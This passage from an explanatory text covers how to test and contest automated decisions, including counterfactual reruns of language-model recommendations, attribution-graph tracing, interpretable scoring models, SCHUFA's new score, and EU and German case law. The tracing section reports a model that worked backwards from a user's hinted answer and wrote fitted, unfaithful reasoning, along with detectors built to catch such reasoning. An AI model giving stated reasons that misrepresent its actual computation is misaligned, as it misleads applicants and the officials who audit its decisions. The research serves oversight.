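| Grant | Nationality may have moved the result, and the reasons leave it out | Nationality may have moved the result, and the reasons disclose it |
| Refuse | No sign that nationality moved the result | The reasons cite a fact that made no visible difference |

The table uses "may" because the program usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same file can get different results on different runs. Suppose the model refuses this applicant in 70 per cent of runs whatever her nationality. One run of each version would then give different results 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If changing her nationality instead lowered the refusal rate to 40 per cent, the two results would differ 54 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). A single pair of runs is therefore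 little evidence of whether nationality affects the refusal rate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also warns against treating the output of one run as definitive evidence about a model's explanations.

The auditor should therefore run each version many times. If the model refuses the original in 21 of 30 runs and the changed file in 12 of 30, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 4 times in 100. Karvonen and colleagues also used 30 responses per version. In one of their cases, a model misstated the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in only 1 of 30, which shows that the names had caused the error.

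A second comparison should change something trivial, such as the file number. If that changes the result just as much, the recommendation is unstable, which is a serious fault but isn't evidence about nationality. The auditor also has to consider other details in the file that suggest a link to Romania, such as the name, the place of birth and the language of the payslips. If these stay the same, the result may be unchanged because they have the same effect as the stated nationality. Changing them all tests for a broader effect but makes it harder to tell which of them mattered.

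Even a careful test of one file can't show how the office's model treats Romanians in general. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, compared pairs of loan, job and university applications on seven models. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often if the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. The difference was clear over 2,500 applications, but most individual decisions stayed the same, so a test of one file would probably have missed it. When the decision changed, only 12.4 per cent of the responses cited religion as a reason. In one pair, the rejection cited the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as a decisive obstacle, the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by good credit, and neither mentioned religion.

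An auditor should not assume which group such effects favour. Every unmentioned effect of gender that Arcuschin and colleagues found favoured women, and every such effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities, although they caution that other features of the applications may have influenced the direction. Two models also preferred loan applications written in a formal tone, which few auditors would have thought to test. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of immigration decisions, language models stated that gender should not count but slightly preferred women, and they showed no strong preference between countries of origin. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports gaps of up to 12 per cent in interview rates once the prompts included realistic details about the employer, so an auditor should use the office's actual instructions.

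None of these comparisons shows whether the Romanian applicant is entitled to the benefit. If both versions lead to a refusal in all 30 of their runs, the model may be making the same mistake about her payslips each time.

### Tracing one output

Rerunning a file can show that a fact affected the result, but not by what steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced such steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Because a single unit in a language model tends to respond to many unrelated things, they trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million units, called features, which often stand for one recognisable thing each, such as Texas or high blood pressure. Only a small fraction of the features are active on any one text.

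The network with these substitute parts is the replacement model. Because it doesn't reproduce the original exactly, the program adds an error term for each text to make up the difference. It also copies the original's attention patterns, which govern how information moves from earlier words to later ones. The outcome, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, behaves identically to the original model, but only on that one input. With the attention patterns and other such quantities held fixed, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

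influence of s on t = activity of s × strength of the connection from s to t

An attribution graph shows the features as points and these influences as arrows, which lead from the words of the prompt to one output token. Researchers remove the weak arrows and group related features by hand.

In a medical example, the prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model answered "visual disturbances". The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but in the graph the features for pregnancy and, less strongly, blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model, its most likely answer changed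 to decreased appetite, a symptom of bile-duct and gallbladder disorders. Features for these disorders, an alternative diagnosis, had also been active in the graph.

They also used the method on a model's written reasoning. The model had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, and multiply it by 5. The user suggested that the final result was 4. The written steps went from the cosine to the result, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards. It had combined the user's 4 with the coming multiplication by 5 and written 0.8 as the cosine. On an easier problem, the graph confirmed that the model had actually calculated the square root it reported. A claimant would like to establish the same kind of difference between reasons that led to a refusal and reasons that the model fitted to it.

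### How much a trace leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Each graph explains one token, whereas a refusal with reasons contains hundreds. The method is also poor at explaining why something did not happen, because the graphs leave out inactive features. If a model ignored a bank statement in the applicant's favour, the features that should have responded to it would be missing from the graph.

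Because the method copied the attention patterns without explaining them, the graph couldn't show why the model had used the user's 4. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added explanations of attention to the graphs, but the graphs still contain error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares several designs for the substitute units on 100 prompts. In the best design, 62 per cent of the influence from prompt to output passed through features, which people can try to interpret, and the rest through uninterpretable error terms.

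Other recent work tries to reduce the human labour. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping features automatically. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) applies tracing to selected words of a model's reasoning to detect departures from its internal computation. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation at each step in words and trains a classifier to recognise unfaithful reasoning. A warning from either detector would give an official grounds to distrust the stated reasons, but would not supply better ones.

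Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, are meant to give a more readable account. One model describes another's internal numbers (activations) in ordinary words, and a third tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a description can do this by identifying an activation without explaining anything. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) finds that the usual training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details, and proposes a different training method to reduce them.

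Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They determined whether the hint was the cause by removing it and asking the question again. Performance improved early in training and then stalled, and refinements that helped on most other tests made no difference on this one. One explanation they offer is that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different input.

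Karvonen and colleagues got a similar result with three tools that read activations, including these autoencoders. They gave another model a transcript and asked it to predict whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant fact and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that had an effect. The experiment didn't include attribution graphs, which represent influence directly.

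Finding that a model represents a fact is weak evidence that the fact determined its decision. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) compared 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The model treated both groups alike, although the difference between them in its activations grew from layer to layer. The researchers could change decisions by adding this difference back in, but they couldn't attribute it to specific features.

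### Could the applicant use a trace?

To trace the Romanian applicant's refusal, a specialist would need the weights of the exact model that the office used and a replacement model trained for it. An office that rents a commercial model usually has neither. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained reader can see the overall picture in a graph within one to two hours, but the follow-up experiments take more time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to models that process images, still relies on human experts to derive the final result. If the 2025 success rate still applies, the applicant would have a three in four chance of paying for a graph that nobody could make much sense of.

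Rerunning the file is far more practical. It requires only the file, the office's instructions and the same version of the model, not the model's weights or a replacement model. Each complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues used 5 to 15 altered prompts and cost roughly one to two dollars. The office could do this for any disputed case, but the applicant would need its help because she doesn't have the instructions and may not know which model the office used.

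Even a successful trace would show her only what caused the recommendation, and she needs to know whether it was justified. If the graph runs from features for missing documents to the word "refuse", the stated reason is faithful, but the payslips may be in an attachment that the model failed to process, or the rules may accept a bank statement instead. A trace would be more useful as evidence against the office. The office would find it hard to defend a strong path from nationality features to "refuse" if suppressing those features in the original model also changed the recommendation. The absence of such a path would prove very little, since Lindsey and colleagues expect their method to miss important computations in many cases.

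The office could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring an official to check the stated reason against the file and the rules and to defend it, as a bank can require of a loan officer. The applicant would still have grounds for complaint if citizens with the same gap in their papers received the benefit, but someone would have to compare many files to discover that.

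## Choosing a model whose reasons can be read

An organisation can avoid most of the problems with explanations by using a model that people can follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that it should do so whenever a decision can seriously affect someone's life.

One of her main examples is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. According to Rudin, three if-then rules about age and past crimes, which a computer learned from data, predict new arrests equally well. Three rules are easy to check. If typists get one entry in a hundred wrong, about 73 per cent of 130-entry questionnaires contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. Rudin suspects that many judges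 don't know about this omission, which they would see at once in a readable model.

Rudin's more principled objection is that a separate explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that matched the model on every input could replace it. This is true of explanations that imitate a whole model. A narrower claim, such as a counterfactual, can be exactly right, but the applicant can't check it without access to the network, whereas she could check a readable model herself.

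### A points card for the loan applicant

A points card lists a few facts and the points for each. Suppose the bank replaces its network with the following card and approves everyone who has at least 1 point:

| Line on the card | Her figure | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| +1 per thousand euros of monthly income | 2 | +2 |
| −1 per thousand euros of debt | 3 | −3 |
| +1 per year at the address | 1 | +1 |
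| Total | | 0 |

She is one point short, so she knows that one more point on any line would have been enough. If the file overstates her debt by 1,000 euros, she can see that her true total is 1 and prove it with a bank statement.

Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on this card because each line counts separately. Their results still depend on whom she is compared with. She scores lower than the established customer by 2 points on income, 1 on debt and 2 on years, but lower than the young applicant by 1 on income and 2 on debt. The bank should therefore send her the whole card rather than one main reason.

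The card doesn't explain its own numbers. Developers often obtain them with logistic regression, which estimates the probability p of repayment from past loans:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × income + b₂ × debt + b₃ × years at address

Scorecard developers scale the model's coefficients and round them to whole points. This scorecard subtracts 1 point per thousand euros of debt because that fitted past borrowers well, and a different scorecard with the same accuracy might have given the applicant the loan.

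She also cannot learn from the card whether she would have repaid. Suppose 80 per cent of past borrowers with 0 points repaid, which is odds of 4 to 1, and each additional point multiplies the odds by 1.5. At 1 point the odds are 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent. If she has 0 points, the bank turns her away although four in five past borrowers with that total repaid.

In experiments that Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people who could see how a simple model estimated apartment prices were better at predicting its output than people who couldn't. But they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

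### One curve for each fact

On the card, every extra thousand euros of income earns a point, even for a millionaire. An additive model replaces the fixed points with curves:

score = a + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years at address)

Each f is a curve learned from the data that can bend, jump or level off. The applicant can check her score by reading the height of each curve at her own value and adding up the heights.

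An additive model could copy how the loan network treats income, with a curve that rises until 3,000 euros and then stays flat. In the second hidden unit, the points deducted for a debt depend on the applicant's years at the address. An additive model couldn't copy this, because its single debt curve deducts the same points from everyone with the same debt. Developers can add a term for debt and years together, which a reader can view as a grid, but each such term makes the model harder to follow.

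Rich Caruana and colleagues used a model of this kind in 2015 to predict deaths from pneumonia. It contained the misleading effect of asthma described earlier, but doctors could see and remove that effect because it was a separate term.

### Concepts and prototypes for images

A doctor could not interpret a curve for a single pixel. Concept bottleneck networks, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore base their predictions on concepts that people have named and labelled in the training images. The first part of the network estimates these concepts, and the second part calculates the prediction from the estimates alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the prediction is the severity of the arthritis. If the network detects bone spurs that a radiologist does not see, the radiologist can correct the estimate, and the network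 recalculates the severity.

The estimates can carry hidden information, which is called concept leakage. Suppose the network gives bone spurs a value of 0.91 in scans from one hospital and 0.93 in scans from another. A radiologist reads both as "bone spurs present", but the second part of the network can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with a network that had to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. It did better than chance even on digits that were neither. Allowing only yes or no for each concept limits leakage but can lower accuracy. In either case, the first part of the network is as opaque as any other neural network.

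Prototype networks justify a prediction by pointing to similar training images. In the version that Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues published in 2019, the network turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists, each taken from a patch of a training image:

class score = sum over prototypes of weight × highest similarity to any patch in the image

A reader sees that the head of this bird resembles the head of a particular bird in the training data, but the network computes similarity from its internal representations of the images. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues made a prototype of a bird's head match a bird's belly by altering a photograph imperceptibly. Ordinary image compression also affected the matches. Even when two patches look alike, the reader can't tell whether the network matched their colour, texture or something people don't notice.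 For a disputed scan, a prototype can prompt a doctor to look again at a particular spot, but it is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped her team find faults in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

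For data in tables, later comparisons mostly support her. When Caruana's team compared pneumonia patients who died with those who survived, an additive model with terms for some pairs of variables gave the patient who died the higher risk in 85.8 per cent of pairs, and a forest of decision trees did so in 84.6 per cent. In 2024, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common methods on twenty sets of tabular data and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. A bank that uses an opaque model on a few dozen facts about each applicant therefore needs to show that the model is better on the bank's own data, and by how much. Some data will contain combinations, like debt and years in the loan network, that a simple model handles badly.

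Image models with readable reasons are usually slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. Koh's concept networks graded knee X-rays as accurately as an ordinary network, but the best one identified about 80 per cent of birds in a standard collection, against 82.5 per cent for the ordinary network. Chen's prototypes lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 percentage points. Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) used other AI models to supply the concepts, so that nobody had to label images by hand, and reached 72 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 76 per cent without the bottleneck. A loss of four points means 40 more errors in every 1,000 images, which in a hospital could outweigh the benefit of readable reasons.

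### Language models built to be read

Leonelli objects that Rudin's advice assumes an organisation can still choose its model. Where language models already process the files, a decision tree cannot replace them. Several teams have therefore tried to make language models more readable.

The largest of these attempts is Steerling-8B, an 8.4-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. It sends its computation through a layer of 33,732 named concepts, whose values a user can change while the model runs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, its average benchmark performance came within about 10 per cent of that of open models of similar size. Those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so some of the gap may be due to Steerling-8B having had less training rather than to its readable design.

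A list of 33,732 concepts is also far too long for a person to survey, since people can handle only about seven things at once, according to Rudin. Changing an internal value may not correct a mistake either. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) examined Steerling-8B and a conventional model, and concludes that such methods could not correct the models' errors even though the models represented the relevant information almost perfectly.

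In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. They could then trace complete mechanisms for simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code. The sparser models were easier to read but less capable, and the researchers didn't yet know how to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

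Leonelli proposes keeping an opaque language model but not letting it make the decision. In his proposal for a benefits office, the language model reads the file and suggests values for facts such as employment, income and residence. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by stated probabilities, checks whether the values fit together, sends doubtful ones back for a second reading and calculates the result. A claimant could challenge a particular variable or link in the diagram. The proposal is still a concept, and Leonelli acknowledges that translating ordinary language into the diagram's variables is an unsolved problem. The Romanian applicant's nationality could still influence how the language model reads her payslips, but she would be able to see which income it had entered and correct it. Where the law fixes the conditions for a benefit, an ordinary program could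 apply them to the extracted facts without using probabilities.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, recently made the change that Rudin recommends. It holds data on about 68 million people, and banks, phone companies and online shops use its scores. Its six older industry scores used more than 250 criteria, whose weights it kept secret (Blasek, 2025, *Umbruch in der Score-Welt*). According to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*, the new score started on 17 March 2026, seven months before Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on what people could demand to know about the old ones.

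The new score runs from 100 to 999 and, as SCHUFA describes it, consists of points for twelve criteria that anyone can add up. One of them is the age of a person's oldest bank contract, for which SCHUFA publishes these points:

| Oldest bank contract | Points |
|---|---|
| None | 18 |
| Less than 3 months old | 0 |
| 3 months | 3 |
| 1 year | 12 |
| 4 years | 23 |
| 10 years | 49 |
| 20 years or more | 69 |

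This is one curve of an additive model, written as steps. Someone who opens a first account with an overdraft drops from 18 points to 0 and has only 12 after a year. SCHUFA explains that people without an account can't overdraw it, while banks don't yet know how a new customer handles credit. Customers can dispute that reason, which they could hardly do with the old scores.

Before the launch, SCHUFA managers said in heise online's *NextGen Scoring* that they expected the new score to predict defaults about as well as the old ones. Newer data had improved the predictions, but removing most interactions between criteria and dropping criteria that were hard to explain had used up the gain. The managers gave no figure for the lost accuracy. They kept logistic regression and ruled out complex AI models because these would be harder to explain.

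Many consumers remain unconvinced. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, collects complaints from March to May 2026. One man with more than 300,000 euros available and no debts felt wronged by his score of 695. Another asked SCHUFA to review his score and was told only that it was correct. A third wanted to correct the date he moved to his address, and SCHUFA asked for an official certificate that he would have had to pay for. The federation chose striking cases, so they don't show how common such problems are.

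Some complaints concern the criteria themselves, such as losing points for moving house or switching to a cheaper bank. Blasek welcomes that a person's age and neighbourhood no longer count, but a 22-year-old told the consumer organisations that he scored badly because his contracts and his time at his address were necessarily short. Blasek also asks whether an answer like "our statistics say so" merely leads from one black box into the next. Her question applies to any points card. SCHUFA has published that a ten-year-old contract earns 49 points, but a customer would need the underlying data to know why.

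The score a customer sees may also differ from the one used to decide her case. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25 per cent of companies have switched from the industry scores to the new one. SCHUFA expects about 50 per cent to have switched by the end of 2026 and gives the rest until the end of 2028.

In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA also sells a separate mortgage score. According to Hesse's summary of their findings in *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026), lenders request this score about 300 times a week, and some large customers can buy additional data drawn from 40 criteria. SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) accepts that a bank can't judge a mortgage of 500,000 euros like a consumer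 loan of 5,000, but criticises SCHUFA for leaving such special scores out of its promise of transparency. A mortgage applicant who has checked all twelve lines of her published score and found them correct may therefore still not know what information the bank saw.

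## Obtaining the reasons in the European Union

In the European Union, this mortgage applicant can demand to know which data the bank used, and the loan applicant whose letter contains only a score of −1 can ask how the bank arrived at it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in every member state since 2018, lets people ask an organisation what data it holds about them and how it uses that data. The organisation must normally answer within a month and without charge, but it can take two more months if the request is complicated.

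For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The highest courts that have dealt with this right in Germany and Austria grant it only if there was a decision of the kind described in Article 22, so the first question in any request for reasons is whether such a decision was made.

### Was it an automated decision, and whose?

Article 22 of the GDPR has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal consequences for the person or affect her about as seriously. It forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract with her, a law permits them and protects her interests, or she has explicitly consented.

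Article 22 of the GDPR clearly applies to the loan applicant if the bank's computer refuses everyone who scores below 0 and nobody looks at the file. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The article may still apply if an employee signs the letter. In guidelines from 2018, the European data protection authorities took the view that human involvement counts only if the employee considers the case and has the authority to decide it differently.

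Many lenders buy scores from a credit bureau, and this used to leave refused customers with no one who would explain the decision. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares this to a game of ping-pong. The bank referred customers to the credit bureau SCHUFA, and SCHUFA replied that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

In case C-634/21, a lender had turned down an applicant, who then asked the credit bureau SCHUFA about the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. Otherwise the bank would owe an explanation it couldn't give, while the bureau that calculated the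 score would owe none. Scoring of this kind is therefore forbidden unless an exception applies, and the German law firm Heuking (2026) notes that the exceptions are narrow.

If the loan applicant's bank bought her score from a bureau, she should write to the bank to ask whose score it used and whether an employee considered her file, and to the bureau to ask how it calculated the score. The 2023 ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it is less clear how it applies within one organisation. If the bank's own network produces the score and a loan officer nearly always follows it, she can still argue that the score was already the decision.

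### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on what people must be told is C-203/22. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient.

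An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by neither giving the customer meaningful information about the logic nor adequately explaining why it couldn't. The ruling was final, but the customer still had no explanation. The court responsible for enforcing the ruling didn't know exactly what Dun & Bradstreet had to do, so it asked the Court of Justice, which answered on 27 February 2025.

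The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of their personal data it used and how. Because of the word "actually", a general description of credit scoring is not enough. The word also makes faithfulness a legal matter, since an explanation that cites factors the calculation didn't use, however convincing, doesn't describe what the company applied.

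The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The loan formula fits on one line, but the bank would still have to tell the applicant that her file shows a debt of 3,000 euros and one year at her address, and that debt counts against her if it comes to more than 1,000 euros for each year she has lived there.

The Court of Justice suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved her if her debt had been 2,500 euros and everything else had been the same. But the court offered this as one possible way to make an explanation clear, so such a statement may not always be sufficient, and applicants may not always be entitled to one.

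Companies often reply that the details are trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that claims this must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law may not set a general rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

Giving a judge the file of network weights in confidence improves on a refusal that nobody can check, but its value depends on who checks the file. The judge can't read the weights any better than the applicant can, so she needs the means to run the network or an expert who has them. If the applicant never sees the file, the applicant's expert can't point out what the judge's expert has missed.

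### Proving that the score mattered

People who only suspect that a score has harmed them are in a weaker position than the Austrian phone customer, who had a refusal to complain about. In a case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court, for example, a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. He asked the credit bureau for information in April 2021, and the data protection authority later ordered the bureau to explain the logic behind the score.

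The lower court upheld that order. It considered it sufficient that the mail-order company could automatically deny customers payment by invoice or instalments after a poor report. On 11 June 2026, more than five years after the man's first request, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the judgment aside because nobody had established that the company had made any particular decision about him, or that the score had led to one. Without those findings, there was still no legal basis for an explanation.

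A customer who has been refused must still connect the refusal to the score, and German appeal courts had disagreed about how. OLG Nürnberg (2025), the higher regional court in Nuremberg, placed the full burden of proof on the customer. It didn't require the bureau to help, because the bureau couldn't see how the bank made its decision either. That is logical for the bureau, but it means the customer can use her right only if the bank volunteers the evidence.

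Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected this approach on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). Pfitzer (2026) describes the first in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. The customer must show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that this company or an affiliated one made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. German courts must then presume that the decision rested largely on the score, unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. It could perhaps do so with evidence that the bank refuses everyone without a permanent job, whatever their score. Hubrig calls the presumption the lightning-and-thunder rule, because a refusal that follows a score so closely probably results from it.

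SCHUFA also argued that banks have a legal duty to examine creditworthiness themselves. The court answered, rightly it seems, that such a duty doesn't show how much weight banks give the score in practice.

A customer should therefore keep the refusal and a record of its date, then ask the bureau which scores it sent, to whom and when. Courts outside Germany aren't bound by the presumption. But lawyers in other EU countries can make the same argument, because the Federal Court of Justice derived the presumption from the EU law principle that people must be able to enforce their EU rights in practice.

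Hubrig objects that the right to an explanation now begins only after the damage is done. Someone who wants to understand her score before she looks for a flat has to wait until a landlord turns her down. The objection is strong for planning or recourse. It matters less for contesting, because without a refusal there is no decision to reverse. Still, a wrong entry in the file is much easier to correct before it has led to a refusal.

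### What SCHUFA has to explain

The letter in the first of the four cases shows how much a person can be told about a score without learning the reason for it. On 4 October 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a table of all the scores it had passed on over the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave a rating level, the probability that he would meet his obligations, and risk ratings for several types of data. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), these types included past defaults, recent credit activity, length of credit history, and general data such as date of birth and gender.

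In enquiries from the same bank, the man's probability ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter gave no reason for the difference. He sued for an explanation of how SCHUFA had calculated his scores. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed this claim. The higher regional court in Dresden partly allowed it, and SCHUFA appealed.

Pfitzer reports that the Federal Court of Justice considered the letter inadequate, provided that the scores had in fact determined a decision. Listing the types of data with ratings from "++" to "−−" isn't enough. SCHUFA must explain the criteria for each rating and how it weighs the types of data against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles such as the widely differing probabilities. It doesn't have to supply a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation.

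The court also rejected SCHUFA's general claim that such explanations would reveal a business secret. As in the Austrian case, even a genuine secret is not absolutely protected, and a court or authority has to weigh both sides' interests.

SCHUFA nevertheless won all four appeals, and the cases went back to Dresden. The Dresden court had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed the claimants, and it now has to examine this for each score. It also has to clarify whether SCHUFA passed the man's "base score" of 20.22 per cent to anyone. SCHUFA maintains that it calculates base scores only to inform the people concerned. If this is true, no decision was based on the man's base score and the GDPR gives him no right to an explanation of it, although it is the figure a consumer is most likely to look at.

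The claimants also have to reword their claims. The Dresden court had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the criteria that influenced the score "most strongly" and to explain how meaningful the score was. The Federal Court of Justice found both phrases too vague. It also held that the GDPR gives no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. A claimant would do better to ask for information that a bailiff could identify, such as the rating criteria for length of credit history and the weight of that type of data in the score sent to a named bank on a given day.

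### Germany's new scoring law

Section 37a of the German Federal Data Protection Act came into force on 20 November 2026, a month after these judgments. It permits, under certain conditions, decisions based on scores that Article 22 would otherwise forbid. It replaces an older provision whose compatibility with EU law the Court of Justice had seriously doubted in 2023. The wording is in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee report on which the German parliament based its vote in April 2026.

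The section covers scores that predict how a person will behave, if a company uses them to decide about a contract, and credit bureaus' scores for people's ability and willingness to pay. The bank's own loan network would therefore probably fall under it as well as SCHUFA. It gives people more information than the GDPR does:

| | GDPR, as the Federal Court of Justice reads it | Section 37a |
|---|---|---|
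| When the duty arises | A company has relied heavily on the score in a decision about a contract | The person asks whoever created the score |
| Weights | How each type of data was rated and weighed against the others | The weights of the categories and of the individual criteria with the most influence |
| How meaningful this particular score is | No duty to explain | Duty to explain |

The first line would address much of Hubrig's criticism. The wording of the duty does not require a refusal and might cover even a base score, though the section is only weeks old and courts may read it more narrowly. The German parliament also included in the law the two expressions that the Federal Court of Justice found too vague for a court order, so claimants who rely on the section should still specify what they want.

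The duty to explain how meaningful a score is comes closest to giving the loan applicant the information she most wants. Her bank might report that 60 of 100 earlier applicants with her score repaid, which would mean a true rate between about 50 and 70 per cent. But a bank that refuses everyone who scores below 0 has no repayment records for such applicants. It would have to estimate the rate from people who scored higher or were customers elsewhere, so she should ask where the figure comes from.

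Section 37a also bans certain data from scores, which gives people grounds for a challenge that don't depend on an explanation method. Scores may not use a person's age, sex, name or address data, payments into and out of bank accounts, data from social networks, or especially sensitive data such as health data. The ban covers two of the items in SCHUFA's old letter, date of birth and gender.

In the loan example, the second hidden unit uses years at the current address. The section doesn't define address data. The bank could argue that the term covers where somebody lives but not how long she has lived there, while the applicant could reply that nobody can calculate how long she has lived at an address without a record of the address. If she is right, the bank is not allowed to use the network at all, and she doesn't need to prove anything about how its weights affected her.

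A recognised statistical method must show that the remaining data are relevant to the prediction. Credit bureaus may also count only certain debts. An unpaid bill that no court has confirmed and the customer has not acknowledged generally counts only if the customer received two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, was warned that a bureau might take the debt into account, and didn't dispute it. Somebody who disputed a bill in writing at the time may be able to have it removed with a copy of that letter.

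Companies have to keep the information behind a score for one year, so a refused customer should request it promptly. She can then contest the decision, state her view and have a human decide. The lender should also have records. The same reform, published in Germany's official law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), requires banks to base credit checks on relevant and accurate information about income and expenses, verify it appropriately, and document the procedures and information they relied on.

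### Complaining to an authority

Anyone can complain to a data protection authority free of charge, while a lawsuit over a small contract is rarely worth the cost. The largest case so far concerning automated decisions began with such a complaint. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October 2026 notice from the European Data Protection Board, 171 French drivers complained about Uber through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French authority passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

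Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when a driver's customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the account permanently. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. The Dutch authority found that these were fully automated decisions forbidden by Article 22, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. It fined the company 824,990,000 euros. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

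The second finding is based on Article 13, which requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions when collecting their data. An applicant can therefore check the bank's privacy notice before she writes to anyone. If the bank states there that it makes no automated decisions, but it refused her four seconds after she sent the form, she could show the authority the notice and the time of the refusal as evidence.

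The fine came only in 2026, for events between 2018 and 2022, and it doesn't give any driver the reasons the system suspected him. A complaint can, however, lead to an order to answer a particular request, as it did in the first decision in the Austrian mail-order case, before the courts became involved.

### When a person makes the decision

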